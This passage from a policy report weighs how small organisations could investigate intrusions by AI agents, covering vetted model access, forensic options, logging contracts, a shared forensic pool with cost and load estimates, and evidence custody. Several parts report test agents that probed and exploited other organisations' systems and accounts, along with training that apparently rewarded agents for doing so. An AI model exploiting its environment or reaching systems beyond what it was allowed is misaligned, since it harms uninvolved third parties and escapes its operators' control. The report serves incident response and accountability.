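| Data storage | Approval brings no exemption | Anthropic keeps data, with an exception for some organisations |
| Remaining refusals | Possible | Possible |

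Both programmes are improvements on July, when Hugging Face met a refusal while examining an attacker's traces. They suit a company that has its own security team and applies early, but are less suitable for one that applies during an incident. Two days is quick for vetting, but under the deadlines proposed earlier, the warning to an affected party would be due within 12 hours at level 3. OpenAI also says that buying its services does not guarantee access.

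The rules on client work matter most for small organisations, because the nursery would hire a forensic firm rather than apply for access itself. A firm with ordinary Defense Access may not use it for the nursery's case. It needs Anthropic's approval for a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A small company should therefore ask whether a forensic firm has this approval before hiring it. A firm that uses its access for a client without approval can lose that access altogether, perhaps in the middle of the investigation.

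If one of Anthropic's agents had entered the nursery's system and the nursery's investigator used Claude to read the logs, Anthropic would hold a copy of the evidence against it. There is no sign that a developer has misused such data, but the nursery's lawyer would rightly object. The investigator would also be relying on a model closely related to the one under investigation, contrary to the US practices. Using an open-weight model on the investigator's own machines, or a model from a different developer, would avoid both problems.

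### Six ways to supply the capacity

Vetted access gives an investigator a better tool, but somebody still has to be the investigator. The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Option | Nearest working example | Who pays | Speed | Access to model internals | Independence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public response team | CISA and other national cyber teams | Taxpayers | Hours for advice, longer for analysis | None without the developer's help | High | Hospitals and power grids come first |
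| Laboratory at a government AI institute | UK AISI, which tests models | Taxpayers | Weeks | Good, while developers cooperate | High, except for its own tests | Developers can withdraw voluntary access |
| Members' pool | ISACs, which share warnings | Members | A day, unless many call at once | Only what contracts secure | Good, if no member dominates | One faulty model hits many members |
| Retained independent evaluators | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The client, or donors | Days with a retainer, weeks without | The best so far, on the developer's terms | Depends on funding and editing rights | Too few people |
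| Insurer panel | Forensic firms approved by cyber insurers | Policyholders | Hours | None | Moderate, since the insurer wants a small claim | The policy may not cover an agent without an attacker |
| Duty on the developer to hand over records and pay | OpenAI's voluntary help to Hugging Face | The developer | Fast, once it knows its agent was involved | Complete | Low, unless somebody else does the analysis | The developer has to recognise its own agent |

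A small company can already ask a national cyber team for help, call its insurer if it has a cyber policy, or pay a forensic firm. All three know how to investigate an ordinary break-in, but few of their staff will have read an agent's trajectory. Independent evaluators know how to read trajectories, but their public investigations have been for large developers. A government laboratory that takes outside companies' cases, a members' pool for agent incidents, and a legal duty on developers exist only as proposals.

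Some companies don't know that their cloud host can also help. Saul's team at Amazon works around the clock for customers anywhere in the world, but it covers only the customer's side of the system. The nursery should ask its cloud host on the first day whether it has a similar team.

Smaller organisations would naturally turn to public teams first, but those teams are short of staff. MeriTalk reports that a Senate proposal would give CISA about $2.68 billion for 2027, including more than $60 million to hire staff for critical positions, and would keep one cybersecurity adviser for each state. An adviser can tell a small firm which logs to save and who to call, but cannot spend three weeks on the nursery's 340 customer records while the state's water companies are waiting for help.

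**Insurer panels** are quicker, and for many small firms they are the only forensic help already paid for. An insurer needs to know what the damage cost and whether the policy covers it, so it has less reason to pay for 200 replays that would help prevent similar behaviour in other people's agents. Before renewing, a company should ask whether its policy covers an intrusion by a test agent that nobody directed to attack, because wording about "malicious" acts could lead to a dispute after an incident.

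Neither a public team nor an insurer's panel can look inside the model, and some causes are visible only there. According to Axios, OpenAI found evidence that training may have reinforced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. In one training run, agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received a reward afterwards. Investigators could not discover this from Hugging Face's servers, even with excellent logs.

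METR has described what outside investigators would need to find such causes. According to The Decoder, this includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also want to train models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour changed. A developer could not give this access to every small business with a complaint, and most of them would have no use for it.

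It makes sense to divide the work. A pool or a forensic firm close to the affected party could establish what the agent reached, copied and changed. A government laboratory with access to the model would be best for studying why it behaved that way. The laboratory would do this once for each model and share the result with everyone whose case involves it.

No government laboratory is ready for this. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, which could help such a laboratory. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a five-member federal body without regulatory powers. It would investigate major incidents, so it would not take the nursery's case. The UK's AISI has much of the expertise, but it also runs risky tests, and somebody else would have to investigate those.

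Independent evaluators come closest to having the right access, but their best-known case depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and Platformer notes that the company was not obliged to make so much detail public. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of new models. He was discussing pre-release tests, but capacity is an even bigger obstacle for incident investigations. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices on one case and then had to write a 91-page report.

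**A duty on developers** would close the biggest gap in the table at the start of this section, the affected firm's lack of a trajectory. OpenAI gave Hugging Face much of what such a duty would require: it identified the models, joined the forensic work and contributed to Hugging Face's own account. The White House task force later told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had harmed. But Hugging Face is a well-known company that had already gone to the police and the public, and OpenAI had strong reasons to help. Alabama's subpoena shows that a state can compel a developer to produce records, but those records go to the attorney general rather than to the firm that needs them to clean up its servers.

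The duty could require the operator, within 24 hours of a credible request, to search its runs for the network address and time that the affected party supplies, and say whether one of its agents was responsible. If so, the operator would hand over the relevant part of the trajectory, with other people's data removed, and pay the reasonable cost of an investigator chosen by the affected party. Where a contractor ran the test, the developer would pay first and then recover the money from the contractor if the contract allows it. Requiring a matching log entry from the affected party's own system, and sending the trajectory only to the investigator, would remove most of the risk that competitors could use false requests to learn about a developer's unreleased models.

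### Securing logs by contract

A deployer or evaluator already has a contract with the company that holds the records, so it does not have to wait for a new law. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), NIST's existing advice on incident response lets companies outsource some or all of their security operations to a well-resourced third party if a contract clearly divides the responsibilities. For AI, participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted audit rights and commitments on evidence, according to ExecutiveGov.

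A useful set of clauses would cover these points:

- **Keeping:** the vendor stores trajectories, tool calls with times, and the model version for two years.
- **Freezing:** on request, at any hour, it stops automatic deletion for the account and period that the customer names.
- **Handing over:** it supplies a readable copy within 24 hours to the customer or to an investigator the customer has chosen.
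- **Warning:** it tells the customer promptly if its own search finds that an agent crossed a boundary in the customer's account.
- **Sharing:** the customer may pass the records to affected parties, investigators and the receiving body.
- **Subcontractors:** resellers and hosts accept the same terms.

The clause on subcontractors matters because a deployer that buys an agent through a reseller may have no contract with the company that stores the trajectory. Even strong contractual rights against the reseller would not get the deployer the trajectory if the reseller has no copy.

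A copy is also useless if nobody can open it or knows what is in it. Saul recommends a reference card that lists each question an investigator might ask, the log that holds the answer and the search to run. For the krone contractor, one line might read: "Did the agent reach the internet? Host traffic records, kept two years, ask the night desk." He advises checking that logs are kept for longer than the organisation normally takes to notice an incident.

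Small customers have too little bargaining power to get a large developer to change its terms. They have a better chance if a trade association or a pool negotiates one set of terms for all of them. Government buyers could also help by refusing products without such clauses, because a vendor that has built the process for a ministry can offer it to other customers at little extra cost.

SANS's readiness check includes a related question about whether a company's incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should list whom to call, what to request, and what the company owes its own customers. Most companies could write that page in an hour. But such a plan would not help the nursery or the wiki's moderator against an operator they had never heard of, so contract clauses cannot replace the legal duty.

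### Sharing one team among 200 members

An evaluator that expects one serious incident every 20 years cannot sensibly employ its own forensic staff, but two hundred such companies could employ a shared team. Some pooled analysis already happens. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the security officers' community at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had produced the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed. Such reviews are cheap and quick, but they help people learn from someone else's incident, whereas a forensic pool would have to send a team to help a member with its own.

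In a hypothetical pool of 200 members, each member has an average of 0.05 incidents a year, so the pool gets 200 × 0.05 = 10 cases a year. If each case keeps one team busy for three weeks, an average of 10 × 3 ÷ 52 = 0.58 cases are open at any time.

The average of 0.58 open cases doesn't show how often cases overlap. If cases are independent, the chance that exactly *k* are open at once follows the Poisson formula, *a*^*k* × *e*^(−*a*) ÷ *k*!, where *a* is that average. There are no open cases 56.2% of the time, one 32.4% of the time, two 9.3% of the time, and three or more about 2.1% of the time, or roughly eight days a year.

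A pool with one team would have a second case waiting for about six weeks of the year, which is too long when evidence is expiring. With two teams, waiting would be rare. If a team of three people and its machines cost $750,000 a year, two teams would cost each member $7,500 a year. The teams would have no cases to work on about 70% of the time, and could use that time to check members' logs and run drills.

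These reassuring figures hold only if incidents are independent. If 60 members use the same coding agent and an update makes it mishandle credentials, many of them will call in the same week. The 2026 cases already include such clusters. The malicious package in the Anthropic case ran on 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had also got into four accounts on four other services.

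Suppose a shared fault hits ten members in one week once every two years, accounting for half of the pool's cases. The pool would still have ten cases a year and a load of 0.58 on average. Three or more cases would overlap about 3% of the time, hardly more than before. But the two teams would sometimes have ten cases at once, which would happen less than a billionth of the time if cases were independent. A manager who looked only at the averages would miss this risk.

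Analysing ten cases two at a time would take 15 weeks, and the last two members would wait 12 weeks for work on their cases to start. If they keep logs for 90 days and took a week to notice the incident, the oldest entries would be gone by then. The pool should therefore copy every member's evidence in the first days, even if nobody can analyse it for months.

It can also use the fact that the cases share a cause. The two teams could spend three weeks on two cases, find the fault, and then need perhaps one week for each of the others. All ten would be finished in seven weeks. If that is still too slow, the pool has to buy surge cover, and the costs differ enormously:

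| Cover for ten simultaneous cases | Cost per member a year | Last member's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, each case from scratch | $7,500 | 12 weeks |
| Two teams, sharing what the first cases show | $7,500 | 6 weeks |
| Two teams, plus eight outside teams on call | $12,300 | None, if they come |
| Ten permanent teams | $37,500 | None |

The on-call price is based on an assumed standby fee of $75,000 a year for each outside team, plus $30,000 for each week a team works. If eight teams are each called out for three weeks every two years, this adds $960,000 a year to the pool's costs.

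On-call forensic teams are the best value if they come, but they may be unavailable when a fault in a popular model also affects companies outside the pool, since those companies would call the same firms. The contract should reserve named people for the pool and make the firm pay if they don't arrive. Firms in different countries, or firms whose other clients mostly use a different model, would be less likely to be busy in the same week.

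A pool should also refuse members that keep no logs. Otherwise it would attract companies that want someone else to reconstruct what they didn't record, and the three-week average would soon be wrong.

### Custody, money and the order of the queue

A pool that investigates incidents for 200 companies would hold their passwords, customer records and details of their embarrassing mistakes. Its operators would have to protect this information from outsiders, from members that compete with one another, and from the developers whose agents caused the incidents.

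Custody of the evidence should start on the first day, with a sealed copy in a store that neither the member nor the developer controls. Analysts work from a second copy. The sealed copy lets an affected party show later that nobody removed an inconvenient line, and protects the operator from being accused of removing one.

**Confidentiality** requires security controls as well as a signed promise. METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories by sensitivity, isolates its networks, gives people only the access they need, and puts information barriers around sensitive material. METR reports that attackers still stole an access key for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The pool would be a more valuable target, so it should keep each case separate, delete files on a fixed date, and pay an outside auditor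 to check that the controls work in practice.

Members also need to know what the pool may disclose. It should be free to warn everyone at risk about a faulty model or setting without naming the member who found it. If both parties to an incident are members, as Example Evaluations and Example Rates might be, each should get its own team, and neither team should see the other's file without permission.

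**Payment** is the easiest way for an investigator to lose independence. Developers should bear much of the cost, since their agents create the work and a wiki's moderator cannot afford an investigator. But an investigator who depends on a developer for the next contract will hesitate to write a critical conclusion. METR refuses payment for such assessments. In the six months to August it raised about $71 million in commitments, which will fund several kinds of work, including incident investigations. Donors can evidently support a few important cases this way, but they are unlikely to pay for a case like the nursery's.

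A levy would suit routine cases better. Every developer above a certain size would pay into a fund each year, whether or not it had an incident, and the fund would assign the investigator. A developer could correct factual errors and ask the investigator to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but it could not edit the conclusions or set the inquiry's scope. Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the period in scope in the Hugging Face case.

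Investigators should also disclose any recent jobs at, shares in or job offers from the companies involved. Banning investigators with such ties would be simpler, but it might leave no one qualified to investigate, because so many of the people who understand these agents have worked for the same few developers. Instead, a second reviewer without those ties could check the findings.

When several cases arrive together, the fund or pool needs an **order of service** that it has published beforehand:

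1. Cases in which an agent, or a credential it stole, still works.
2. Cases that threaten someone's safety or an essential service.
3. Cases in which evidence will soon expire.
4. Everything else, in order of arrival.

Requests for priority should be refused, whether they come from a large member that pays more or a developer that wants its case finished before reporters call. Copying the logs from every case should happen before any analysis, because it takes an hour or two and keeps lower-priority cases from becoming impossible to investigate while they wait.

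The order should apply to non-members too. The wiki's moderator would never have paid $7,500 a year for forensic cover. He had no contract with OpenAI and probably no insurance for the wiki. The levy should pay for cases like his. An analyst with access to the right logs could have told him in an afternoon what was writing on his pages.
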